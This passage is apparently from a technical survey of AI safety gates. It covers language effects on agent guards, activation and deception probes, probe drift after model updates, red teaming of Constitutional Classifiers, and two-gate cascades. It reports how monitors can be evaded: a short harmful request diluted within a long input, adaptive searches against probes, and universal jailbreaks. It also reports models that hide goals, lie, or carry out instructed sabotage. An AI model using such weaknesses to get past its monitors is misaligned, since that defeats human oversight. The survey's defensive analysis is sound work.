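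In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested the effect of language alone. They translated only the user's request in 1,220 labelled agent steps and left the tool calls, logs and labels unchanged. They also measured how often each guard changed its verdict when they changed only the spaces, and subtracted that rate from the rate of verdict changes after translation.

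Among nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, translation changed 1.5% of verdicts in French and 4.4% in Amharic, after subtracting the baseline rate of changes. The effect on errors differed between guards. Nemotron Nano 9B's recall fell by 7.4 points in Amharic, while a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model's false positive rate, the share of safe steps it blocked, rose by 5 points. ShieldAgent, a guard built for agents, changed 12% of its verdicts in Swahili before the baseline adjustment, but its false positive rate fell.

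The effect on a single task can be much larger. After the researchers translated one instruction into Turkish, a guard called TS-Guard blocked 92% of the agent's steps on that task, up from 12%, which would make the agent almost unusable for a user with that task.

The strongest models' verdicts barely changed across languages. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts in every language, and also when Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the user's request. It could recognise the attacks in this benchmark without knowing what the user had asked for. That would not be enough for Ray's paired cases, where a legitimate action and an attack differ only in the source of the instruction.

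## Probes that read the monitored model's activations

Input length can also change between training and use. Activation probes are especially sensitive to this because they have to combine information from every token into one classification.

### From activations to a verdict

The simplest linear probe applies its weights to the average activation. Scoring each token separately and then averaging the scores gives the same result, and it also allows other ways of combining them. The calculation then has three steps:

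1. For each token j, the probe multiplies each number in the activation xⱼ by its weight and adds up the results. The sum, sⱼ = w · xⱼ, is the token's score.
2. The probe combines the token scores into a single score s.
3. The probe adds the constant b and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, p = 1 / (1 + e^−(s + b)).

Suppose an activation had only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), and the weights were (1.5, −0.5, 2). The token's score would be 3 + 0.5 + 1 = 4.5. If the combined score were also 4.5 and b were −2, p would be 0.92.

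Training adjusts the probe's weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln(p) for a harmful example and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless one, where p is the probe's estimated probability that the example is harmful. When p is 0.92, the loss is only 0.08 if the example is harmful but 2.5 if it is harmless, so confident mistakes change the weights most.

There are several ways to carry out step 2.

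| Method | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Mean | Average of all token scores |
| Attention | Weighted average, with learned weights that depend on each token |
| Maximum | Highest token score |
| Maximum over rolling windows | Highest average over any T consecutive tokens |

An attention probe learns two lists of weights, q and v. The score of token j is v · xⱼ, where xⱼ is the monitored model's activation vector at that token. The token's share of the average is exp(q · xⱼ) divided by the sum of exp(q · xₖ) over all tokens k. The probe can therefore learn to give informative tokens a larger share and nearly ignore the rest.

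### Ten harmful tokens among 100,000

Suppose harmless tokens score −2, harmful ones score 8, b is 0, and the gate flags any input with a combined score above 0. Suppose also that an attention probe gives each harmful token 148 times the weight of a harmless one because its q · xⱼ is 5 higher. The table shows the results for ten consecutive harmful tokens in a short prompt and in a very long one.

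| Method | 20 tokens, ten harmful | 100,000 tokens, ten harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.0 | −1.999 |
| Attention | 7.9 | −1.85 |
| Maximum | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Maximum over windows of ten | 8.0 | 8.0 |

In the long prompt, the ten harmful tokens raise the mean by only 0.001, so the probe misses them. The attention probe also misses them because, although each harmful token has 148 times the normal weight, all ten together have only about 1.5% of the total.

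Taking the maximum solves this problem but causes false alarms, because each extra harmless token is another chance for a high score. If each harmless token independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, the probe would flag 0.1% of harmless prompts with 100 tokens, 63% of those with 100,000, and nearly all of those with a million. Flagging only 1% of harmless prompts with 100,000 tokens would require a chance per token of about 1 in 10 million. Real token scores aren't independent, so these figures are only a rough guide.

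Averaging a probe's scores over a rolling window of ten tokens keeps one stray high score from triggering it, while still catching a run of harmful tokens. If one stray token scores 8 and the other nine score −2, the average is −1, which is below the threshold, whereas ten consecutive harmful tokens that each score 8 still average 8. But the probe would miss ten harmful tokens scattered through a long text, because each would look like a stray one.

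### Probes for cyber misuse on Gemini

Kramár and colleagues compared these designs on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the probes on 3,175 examples, all short prompts or conversations with several turns. The attacks were requests for help with hacking, and the harmless examples came from ordinary traffic and other data unrelated to security. For each design, they trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on a validation set, which they also used to set its threshold.

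The validation set contained only short attacks and short harmless prompts that had nothing to do with coding, while the ordinary traffic in the test set consisted entirely of coding requests. The test set also included harmless questions about security, attacks that developed over several turns, known jailbreaks, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, which the researchers call automated red teaming. Its long prompts contained a request buried among code repositories, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

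The table shows the share of ordinary traffic that each classifier flagged and the share of attacks that it missed.

| Classifier | Short traffic flagged | Long traffic flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Red-team attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
| Same, trained on long inputs | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 35.5% |
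| Attention-trained, maximum | 1.9% | 44.0% | 8.4% | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Rolling windows (selected) | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

The results match the arithmetic. The mean probe missed nearly every long attack, and the attention probe missed most of them. The attention probe flagged none of the long ordinary traffic, although Kramár and colleagues write that attention probes flag too much on long inputs. The maximum probe caught every long attack but flagged 44% of long ordinary traffic. It also flagged 70% of harmless conversations about security, so its low miss rate on red-team attacks is weak evidence that it recognises them.

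The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected first passes the activations through a small neural network, so it is not a linear probe. It then takes attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest. It missed 3.0% of long attacks, although it had not been trained on any.

Kramár and colleagues' linear probe may be a weaker baseline than necessary. On a set of public classification tasks, it had a median AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.94 for an ordinary logistic regression from earlier work. They think the gap arose because they had tuned their training settings for larger probes. Better settings could improve the probe's result on short attacks, but averaging over tokens would still dilute a short request in a million-token input.

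Training on long inputs also works, but it is expensive. If each activation had 4,000 two-byte numbers, a million-token prompt would produce 8 gigabytes of data from one layer. The activations for Kramár and colleagues' long training set did not fit in their accelerator chips' memory, so the software had to keep moving data in and out, which made training 22 times as expensive. The resulting attention probe missed 1.3% of long attacks, only slightly fewer than the rolling probe.

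A prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half as many red-team attacks as the selected probe, but cost more than 10,000 times as much to run. Kramár and colleagues therefore also tested a cascade that sends only uncertain cases to Flash.

### How a 42% miss rate fits into a 2.64% error

Kramár and colleagues summarise each classifier with a weighted average of its error rates on the nine test sets:

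error = Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here eᵢ is the error rate on test set i and wᵢ is that set's weight. The weight is 50 for each of the two sets of ordinary traffic, 5 for each of the five sets of attacks, and 2 for each of the two sets of harmless security questions. The selected probe's error is 2.64%.

The published totals don't fit these weights. With the stated weights, the selected probe's error would be

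(50 × 1.93 + 5 × 82.73 + 2 × 18.19) / 129 = 4.2%

where 1.93, 82.73 and 18.19 are the sums of its error rates, in percentage points, on the three kinds of test set. If misses have a weight of 2 instead of 5, the result is 2.6%, and every other total in the main table fits that weight as well. The difference affects comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a clearly lower published error than the probe, at 2.21%, but the two would be almost level with the stated weights.

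The average depends mostly on ordinary traffic with either set of weights. In the published totals, the two sets of ordinary traffic have 88% of the weight and the red-team set has less than 2%, so missing 42.5% of the red-team attacks adds only about 0.7 points to the error. If the probe had missed every red-team attack, its total error would have been about 3.7%.

This weighting is reasonable for a company that mainly wants to avoid disturbing ordinary users, but the total error isn't the share of attacks that get through. Under an earlier version of the measure that gave misses even less weight, the same probe design had a total error of only 0.88%, but it missed 70% of red-team attacks and twice as many short attacks. Kramár and colleagues raised the weight because those miss rates were too high.

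### High-stakes conversations

Averaging works better when the evidence is spread through the text. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations where a mistake could cause serious harm, such as a request for urgent medical advice. The best designs used the mean, attention, or a softmax average that gives more weight to high-scoring tokens. Probes using only the maximum or the last token did worse, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. The texts were also comparatively short, at no more than 4,000 tokens.

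GPT-4o wrote the roughly 8,000 training examples. To stop the probes from relying on words such as "emergency" or "trivial", the researchers trained a simple word-counting classifier and removed examples containing the words that best predicted the label. This only partly worked, as word counts still predicted 88.9% of the training labels and the finished probe flagged a harmless question about carrying a food delivery through emergency exit doors.

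On six datasets from other sources, the best probes had an average AUC above 0.91. Fine-tuned or prompted language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters scored about the same but used roughly a million times as much computation. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model. The researchers conclude that neither probes nor language models could work alone if false alarms directly affected users.

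According to the researchers' summary, adding 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would run raised the average AUC from 0.91 to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97, higher than a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers did not give the fine-tuned language models the same extra examples, so the results don't show that probes make better use of them than those models would.

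Collecting such examples could be difficult for a rare harm. Half of the 256 examples, or 128, were high-stakes. If 1 exchange in 10,000 were harmful, an operator sampling traffic at random would have to label about 1.3 million exchanges to find that many harmful ones.

The test sets were also cleaner than real traffic, because the researchers removed cases that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous. GPT-4o supplied the labels too, so a probe could do well partly by learning GPT-4o's idea of high stakes. However, people agreed with GPT-4o's labels 86.7% of the time, more often than they agreed with one another.

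### Can a probe detect a lie?

In principle, probes have an advantage over text classifiers in detecting deception. Two models can give the same answer even if only one represents it as true. A text classifier can't distinguish the two cases, but the models' activations might differ. Researchers disagree about how well probes detect deception.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) cites one study in which probes performed well and another in which they performed poorly. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes on responses to contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, and the probes achieved an AUC of 0.96 to 0.999 on new cases of strategic deception. Taufeeque and colleagues tested probes on models that had undergone reinforcement learning. On unfamiliar kinds of data, the average AUC across four models was only 0.376, even though the training had never rewarded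 the models for evading the probe.

A deception probe can fail when only the dataset changes. *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes* reports a test with five models and three datasets. The average AUC was between 0.88 and 0.91 when a probe's training and test examples came from the same dataset, but 0.468 when they came from different ones. Eleven of the 30 cross-dataset results were below 0.5, and those eleven must have averaged 0.41 or less to produce an average of 0.468.

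A probe can tend to rank cases in the wrong order like this even if the model has not learned to hide the truth from it. Jayabahu shows this with a game in which the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should tell the truth to an ally and lie to a rival.

| Who asks | Secret bit | Answer the game requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

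In every ally case, the truth and the answer the model is required to give are the same. A developer who trains a probe only on these cases may think it detects the truth when it actually detects the required answer. This is another example of underspecification. In the rival cases the two labels are opposites, so a probe that follows the required answer perfectly would have an AUC of 0 as a truth detector.

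Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to a rival every time. A probe trained only on cases with an ally had an average AUC of 0.006 on rival cases at the model's final layer. A probe trained on both kinds of case had an AUC of 1.000, so the activations still contained information about the truth.

Another experiment shows that testing a probe on honest answers can't reveal the problem. Jayabahu compared two probes on Llama-3.1-8B, one trained with the test prompt and the other with a different prompt. Both classified every held-out ally case correctly, but on the same rival cases one had an AUC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

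The game is far simpler than real deception. Its prompt states the secret bit, so the successful probe may have read a stored copy of the prompt instead of anything like a belief. That probe also had about twice as much training data as the one that failed. Jayabahu claims only that a very low AUC does not prove that a model has lost or hidden the truth, not that the earlier failures had the same cause.

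### More data for deception probes

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested whether much more varied training data would help. Their dataset, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. A transcript counts as deceptive if the model's last reply contradicts something the model should know, usually because the conversation has already established the fact.

About three quarters of the transcripts end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The dataset pairs honest and dishonest first answers with honest and dishonest replies to the follow-up. This makes "Yes" true in some transcripts and false in others, so a probe can't succeed just by recognising the word.

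The researchers tested the probes on AI agents doing computer tasks. In some runs, they secretly instructed the agent to pursue a harmful side task. After each action, they appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and supplied the answer themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No". The action's score was the difference between the probe's scores for the two answers.

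| Test environment | Best probe, AUC | Best text monitor, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| BashArena | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The text monitors were language models that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The difference between the probes and these monitors was larger at a 1% false positive rate. On Qwen3.5-397B, the largest Qwen model tested, one probe design flagged a larger share of the steps after the sabotage began than a monitor based on Kimi K3 did, by 25 to 28 percentage points. The best probe also beat the monitor at that false positive rate on the other two agents in this comparison. The probes' performance in SHADE-Arena was still improving when the researchers ran out of training data.

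There are several reasons for caution:

- Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold on the test data itself, so that exactly 1% of harmless steps exceeded it. An operator can't do this for new tasks.
- The rate applies to single steps. If false alarms were independent, an honest run of 50 steps would have a 39% chance of at least one.
- Monitors based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did worse than the best open-weight monitors because their providers blocked many of the requests. The comparison therefore doesn't show how probes would do against these models if the providers allowed every request.
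- The agents pursued the side task because the researchers told them to, so the result doesn't settle whether the probes would catch sabotage that a model had learned through rewards.

Some of the other tests did not rely on instructions to lie. Several models developed in China make false statements about politically sensitive topics. On all but the smallest model, every probe design distinguished these statements from truthful answers with an AUC of at least 0.98.

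Results were more mixed for eight versions of a model that had a hidden goal and denied it. The probe's AUC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five versions but 0.63 for another. The model's probability of admitting the lie was about as informative, with a median AUC of 0.913 compared with 0.908 for the probe.

One of the eight models steered business customers towards a fictional cloud provider but behaved normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of the model's denials of this goal to business customers, at a 2% false positive rate, but only 2% of the same denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it talks to free users. Whatever the reason, testing a model in one context may not reveal a goal it pursues in another.

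### Training on text another model wrote

Developers often have few examples of the monitored model misbehaving, so they train the probe on text from other models or from people. Researchers call this off-policy text, as opposed to on-policy text, which the monitored model wrote itself. The difference could matter because a model may have different activations when it reads someone else's lie than when it is lying.

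Kirch and colleagues compared four kinds of training data, according to PaperNotes' *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*, a summary of their 2026 paper:

- natural on-policy text, in which the behaviour arises by itself;
- incentivised on-policy text, in which the situation gives the model a reason for the behaviour;
- prompted on-policy text, in which the researchers ask for it;
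- off-policy text.

Probes performed well when the data changed if they targeted behaviours visible in the text, but not if they targeted behaviours that depend on intent, such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a task). Kirch and colleagues propose testing a probe on incentivised examples, because failure there helps to predict failure in real monitoring.

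The results with FIBS suggest that off-policy training can still work if the data are varied enough. Most of the models that Hollinsworth and colleagues probed contributed no text to FIBS, and none contributed more than 3% of it, yet the probes detected sabotage in what those models wrote. This is consistent with Kirch and colleagues' advice to test on the model's own behaviour, which is how Hollinsworth and colleagues found that their probes worked.

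### When the monitored model changes

A probe's weights are only meaningful for activations from the model it was trained on, whereas a guard model can read text from any model. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, with harmful prompts near (2, 0) and harmless ones near (−2, 0). A probe with weights (1, 0) gives them scores of about 2 and −2. An update to the model then moves the harmful prompts to around (0.2, 2) and the harmless ones to around (−0.2, −2). The old probe's scores are now about 0.2 and −0.2, so small random variations could cause it to misclassify prompts. A new probe with weights (0, 1) would separate the prompts as well as the old one did before the update.

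Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two small models, updated the models in twelve ways, and retested the unchanged probes. The table shows how often a probe's AUC fell by at least 0.05.

| Update | Large drop in AUC |
|---|---|
| Quantisation (storing weights with fewer bits) | 1.9% |
| LoRA (fine-tuning through a small set of added weights) | 43.3% |
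| QLoRA (the same on a quantised model) | 53.8% |

Some probes were much more fragile than others. Across all the updates, large drops occurred in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal data, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for requests the model should refuse.

AUC can also understate the damage to a gate. For the high-stakes probes, the median loss of AUC was only 0.014, but the median loss of recall at a 1% false positive rate was almost 12 points. The recall figure is imprecise because each test set had at most about 150 harmless examples, so a 1% rate allowed only one false alarm.

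Duan retrained the probes on the updated models and recovered most of the lost performance, which suggests that the information had moved rather than disappeared. Another repair avoids the need for labelled examples. The developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fits a formula that converts the new activations into the old ones, and applies the old probe to the converted activations. In a targeted test, this repaired all 111 damaged cases. Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC back above 0.70, which is a low standard for a gate.

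Shire and Kim found that this repair does not reliably restore the false positive rate. They tested two ways of fitting the conversion, each in 27 cases. At the old threshold, the false positive rate was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases with one method and in 13 with the other. An operator who converts the activations therefore still has to reset the threshold using harmless prompts.

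Large changes in the false positive rate, like the jump on Mistral 7B, were common in Shire and Kim's tests. In 11 of 18 combinations of model update and dataset, the rate at the old threshold at least doubled or fell by at least half. The AUC never changed by more than 0.006, and none of the 18 probes would have counted as damaged under Duan's criteria.

Shire and Kim propose a check that needs no new labels. The operator runs stored harmless prompts through the updated model and uses the mean and spread of the probe's scores to estimate the new false positive rate. For example, if the scores followed a bell curve, a threshold set for a 1% rate would be 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. An update that raised every score by half a standard deviation would increase the rate to about 3.4%. Across many layers and updates, this check found 92% of the cases in which the rate had doubled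 or halved, while a rule based on the AUC found 2%. Because the check uses only harmless prompts, it can't show whether the probe still catches harmful ones.

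## Deliberate evasion and gates in series

Gates can fail by accident when the traffic or the monitored model changes. A gate that blocks dangerous requests also faces people who deliberately search for its mistakes. Its average error on a fixed test set is a poor predictor of how often these attackers will succeed, so developers pay people to attack the gate and often run several gates in series.

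### One hundred tries at a 1% miss rate

Suppose a gate misses 1% of harmful requests, and someone makes 100 independent attempts drawn at random from the same mix as the test set. The chance that the gate catches all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one miss is about 63%. With 500 attempts, the chance of at least one miss is over 99%.

Real attempts are neither independent nor random. If harmful requests come in 100 equally common types, and the gate always misses one type and always catches the other 99, its miss rate is still 1%. Rewording a request will never get it through if it remains a type the gate catches, but anyone who finds the missed type will succeed every time and can tell others.

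Adaptive testing, in which testers change their attacks in response to the gate's behaviour, has defeated many published defences that did well on fixed tests. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore treats good results against non-adaptive attacks as necessary but not sufficient to show that a defence is robust.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reports that one of its activation probes separated ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.93. When a program used knowledge of the probe to search for prompts, the probe blocked none of the prompts it found.

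Passing a weak adaptive test can also give developers false confidence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences whose designers had already tried adaptive tests of their own. Kramár and colleagues found that giving an attacking model feedback on its earlier attempts didn't help it. So a program that adjusts its attempts is not always a harder test than one that doesn't, and developers still rely on skilled people.

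### From written rules to training data

Anthropic has published two studies of gates that it tested this way. In the first, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduced Constitutional Classifiers, which they trained mainly on examples that language models had written. The process has four steps:

1. Staff write a constitution, which here means a list of forbidden topics and a list of permitted ones. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes obtaining restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes explaining school chemistry.
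2. A language model without training to refuse writes requests on all these topics, then writes both harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. Software produces variants of each example by translating it, rewording it or giving it the form of a known jailbreak.
4. The developers add harmless requests and answers from contractors, then fine-tune language models on the whole collection.

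If the policy changes, the developers can edit the lists and generate new data without waiting for people to label thousands of examples. Using one model to write both harmful and harmless examples should also make it harder for a classifier to succeed by recognising the source. The contractors' texts are an exception because they are all harmless.

Adding examples generated from the permitted list improved robustness by over 40%. Sharma and colleagues think these examples helped the classifiers recognise the kind of harmless requests the team used to set thresholds, which would allow a lower threshold that stops more attacks. The permitted list covered ordinary chemistry, everyday subjects and harmful subjects unrelated to chemistry, such as phishing. It included the last group because the classifiers were meant to detect only chemical weapons. Leaving out any one of the three groups made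 the classifiers worse.

The classifiers also worked better when the researchers started from a model without safety training. A model that has already learned to avoid all discussion of explosives, for instance, may have trouble learning a narrower rule.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier with downloadable weights that follows a similar plan. Its constitution pairs each harmful category with harmless examples close to the boundary. The detailed categories organise the training data, so when the classifier fails, its developers can see which part of the policy needs more examples.

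### Red teaming the first version

Red teaming means having people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Sharma and colleagues were mainly concerned with universal jailbreaks, strategies that reliably get detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. They reasoned that building a weapon takes many steps, so someone without expertise would need reliable help with almost all of them.

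They illustrate this with a simple model of a 50-step project. With full answers, each step succeeds 95% of the time, so the project succeeds 7.7% of the time. If the classifiers halve the detail in 40% of the answers, and steps with those answers succeed 50% of the time, the average success rate per step falls to 77% and the chance of completing all 50 steps falls to about 1 in 470,000. The model overstates the protection because it assumes that steps are independent and that nobody can recover from a failed step by asking again.

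They worked on the test with HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying outsiders to find security flaws. Of the 405 people they invited, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked by the classifiers at least three times. Participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for a reward of up to $15,000.

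A language model graded each answer against a list of key points taken from an unguarded model's answers. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as much as the unguarded model's answer.

The participants submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions at that standard, although nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. Many of the best reports scored well because of weaknesses in the grading, and the researchers believe the scores overstate how useful the answers were.

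The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% interval of about 3,200 to 7,400. They calibrated this estimate using participants' self-reported hours, which may have made it too high.

Although none of the 183 people succeeded, the success rate among similar people could still be as high as 1.6% by the 3/n rule. Attackers may differ from the people tested, and one success would be enough if the person shared the method.

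One reported evasion first looked completely successful, but the cause was a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending text for a short time after the classifier had flagged it. The classifier had worked correctly, so a test of the classifier alone would have missed the problem.

### A version that people could use

The prototype that these participants attacked refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Its results therefore show what a very strict gate can do, but a company could hardly offer one that strict to customers.

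Sharma and colleagues then built a version with a longer permitted list, more training data and new thresholds. On 5,000 conversations from real traffic, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), which was not statistically significant. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

This version covered only chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the improved method to the wider constitution from the red-teaming programme, the false positive rate on real traffic was about 1.74%. Chemists would also have noticed the gate more than other users:

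| Harmless material | Blocked by the chemical-weapons classifiers |
|---|---|
| Sample of all traffic | 0.38% more refusals |
| Users' chemistry questions | 3.4% more refusals |
| MMLU chemistry questions | 1.5% |
| GPQA chemistry questions | 26% |

MMLU and GPQA are sets of exam-style questions, and GPQA's are much harder. Larger classifiers generally blocked fewer of these questions while catching the same share of attacks, so at least some of the errors came from the classifiers' limited ability in chemistry.

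The researchers also tested this version's robustness differently, by running 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts against it. The success rate fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them. Some of these prompts used methods that were absent from the training data, but the set was fixed, so the test could not measure what would happen once people began to study the classifiers.

Anthropic got better evidence in February 2025 by inviting the public to attack a system that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. Over seven days, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get it to answer eight questions. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, so a five-day test would have recorded no complete success. Four participants succeeded in the last two days, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak.

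The demonstration was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told participants whether their answers were good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week. On a live service, the company could investigate users who repeatedly triggered flags and update the classifiers.

### Judging the answer together with the question

The first version used one classifier for the request and another for the answer. Neither could detect harm that was apparent only when the request and answer were read together, as with the reagents disguised as food flavourings.

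For the second study, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which judges the answer in context. They found that their ordinary request classifier could judge answers this way without special training. It needed 50% more compute than the pair, because a larger model now had to read the answers as well as the requests.

They then built two systems that need less compute. One puts a smaller exchange classifier in front of the main one. The other, intended for production, puts an activation probe there instead. Red teamers attacked all four systems, again with eight questions about weapons. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it drew out answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

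| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two exchange classifiers in series | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The rates fall in the order the researchers hoped for, but the counts are very small. One discovery in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.028 per thousand, which is higher than the rate measured for the separate classifiers. Even that range is valid only if the attempts are independent, and people usually send many related attempts while developing one idea.

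The tests also differed. Between the second and third systems, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants practice questions with grading guides, and changed the rewards. The systems guarded different Claude models too, though the researchers doubt this mattered much.

The systems rank less clearly by the time needed to find an attack than by the number of attempts. The only attack on the exchange classifier that got all eight questions answered took 100 hours to find. High-risk attacks on the two classifiers in series took an average of 33 hours, and the one high-risk attack on the production system took 30.

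Participants in the reward programme found no universal jailbreak for the two classifiers in series. Expert testers outside the programme found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort. For the production system, the paper reports about 1,700 hours of red teaming without a universal jailbreak. The experts' success against the previous system is a reason for caution about that result.

### How far refusals fell

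The production system flagged 0.05% of real exchanges with Claude Sonnet 4.5 between December 1, 2025 and January 1, 2026. This was a shadow deployment, meaning the classifiers' verdicts had no effect on users.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but the two figures come from different measurements. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals across a sample of 5,000 conversations, for classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. The 0.05% is a flag rate across a month of traffic, for classifiers with a wider scope.

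Cunningham and colleagues also ran their own version of the older design on real traffic, where it refused 0.073%. The production system's refusal rate is about a third lower than that, but higher than the rates of the two intermediate systems. The clearest gain was in compute, which fell to less than a twentieth of what the older design used.

### Two thresholds and a second opinion

In the general form of a cascade, the cheap gate has two thresholds. With invented values of 0.2 and 0.9, the rule is:

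- If the cheap gate's score is 0.2 or lower, the exchange passes.
- If the score is 0.9 or higher, the system flags the exchange.
- If the score is between the two, the expensive gate decides.

The first gate's errors outside the middle band of scores are final because the second gate never receives those exchanges. For example, it never receives a harmful exchange that scored 0.1 or a harmless one that scored 0.95.

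Some cascades have only the lower threshold, so both gates must flag an exchange before the system blocks it. Suppose a service again handles a million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful. The first gate flags 5% of harmless exchanges and misses 2% of harmful ones. Among the exchanges that reach it, the second gate flags 1% of the harmless ones and misses 8% of the harmful ones.

| | Harmful exchanges flagged | Harmless exchanges flagged | Precision |
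|---|---|---|---|
| First gate alone | 98 | 50,000 | 0.2% |
| Both gates | 90 | 500 | 15% |

Nearly all the first gate's flags are false, but a false flag at this stage only uses some extra computation. Misses matter more because even a perfect second gate could not catch the two harmful exchanges that the first one missed. Developers therefore set the first threshold low. Cunningham and colleagues chose one that flagged the vast majority of their internal red-teaming examples.

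In this example, the second gate's false alarm rate is 1% on harmless exchanges that the first gate has flagged. That rate could be much lower on ordinary traffic, because the harmless exchanges that the first gate flags are the ones that look most suspicious. A developer who measures the second gate on ordinary traffic and multiplies the two gates' rates will therefore tend to underestimate the cascade's false alarms.

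### When either gate may flag

If either gate can block an exchange by itself, a harmful exchange gets through only when both gates miss it. Two gates that each miss 10% of harmful exchanges would together miss 1% if their errors were independent, but still 10% if they missed exactly the same exchanges. Adding a second gate can also increase false positives. Two gates that each flag 0.5% of harmless traffic could together flag up to 1%.

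Alotaibi and Ahmed give the formula for cases in between. If the gates' miss rates are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For two miss rates of 10%, this is 1% plus 9% times the correlation.

| Correlation between misses | Harmful exchanges that both gates miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
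| 1 | 10.0% |

Even gates with completely different designs can make strongly correlated errors, because some requests are hard for every gate. Suppose 90% of harmful requests are easy and each gate misses 2% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each gate misses 82% of those. Each gate then misses 10% overall. Even if the two gates' errors are independent within each group, 6.8% of all harmful requests get past both gates, compared with 1% if the errors were fully independent. An attacker who looks for hard requests will make the overlap larger.

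### Google's cascade

Kramár and colleagues built a two-threshold cascade from the probe they had selected for detecting cyber misuse and a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash. To choose the thresholds, they started by sending every case to Flash. They then let the probe decide cases from both ends of its score range, passing those with the lowest scores and flagging those with the highest. At each step, they picked whichever end added less error per call to Flash avoided.

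The best cascade sent about 8% of cases to Flash (about 3% according to an appendix) and had a lower weighted error than the probe or Flash alone. A cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash also had a lower error than Flash. Sending Flash more cases than the best cascade did made the results worse, so the probe must have been right about some cases that Flash got wrong. Flash was a better second stage than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost.

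The error bars are wide and overlap for most of the options compared, so the order could change with new data. The researchers also chose the best cascade by its results on the test data, which makes it look slightly better than it is, although they don't consider this a serious problem. More than a third of the test cases were attacks, so the share of live traffic that needs a second opinion could be quite different.

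As the previous section explained, false alarms on ordinary traffic dominate this weighted error, so it can fall even when just as many determined attackers succeed. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't greatly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

### Anthropic's production cascade

In Anthropic's production system, a linear probe scores every exchange as Claude writes its answer. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to an exchange classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system refuses about 1 in 110 of those exchanges.

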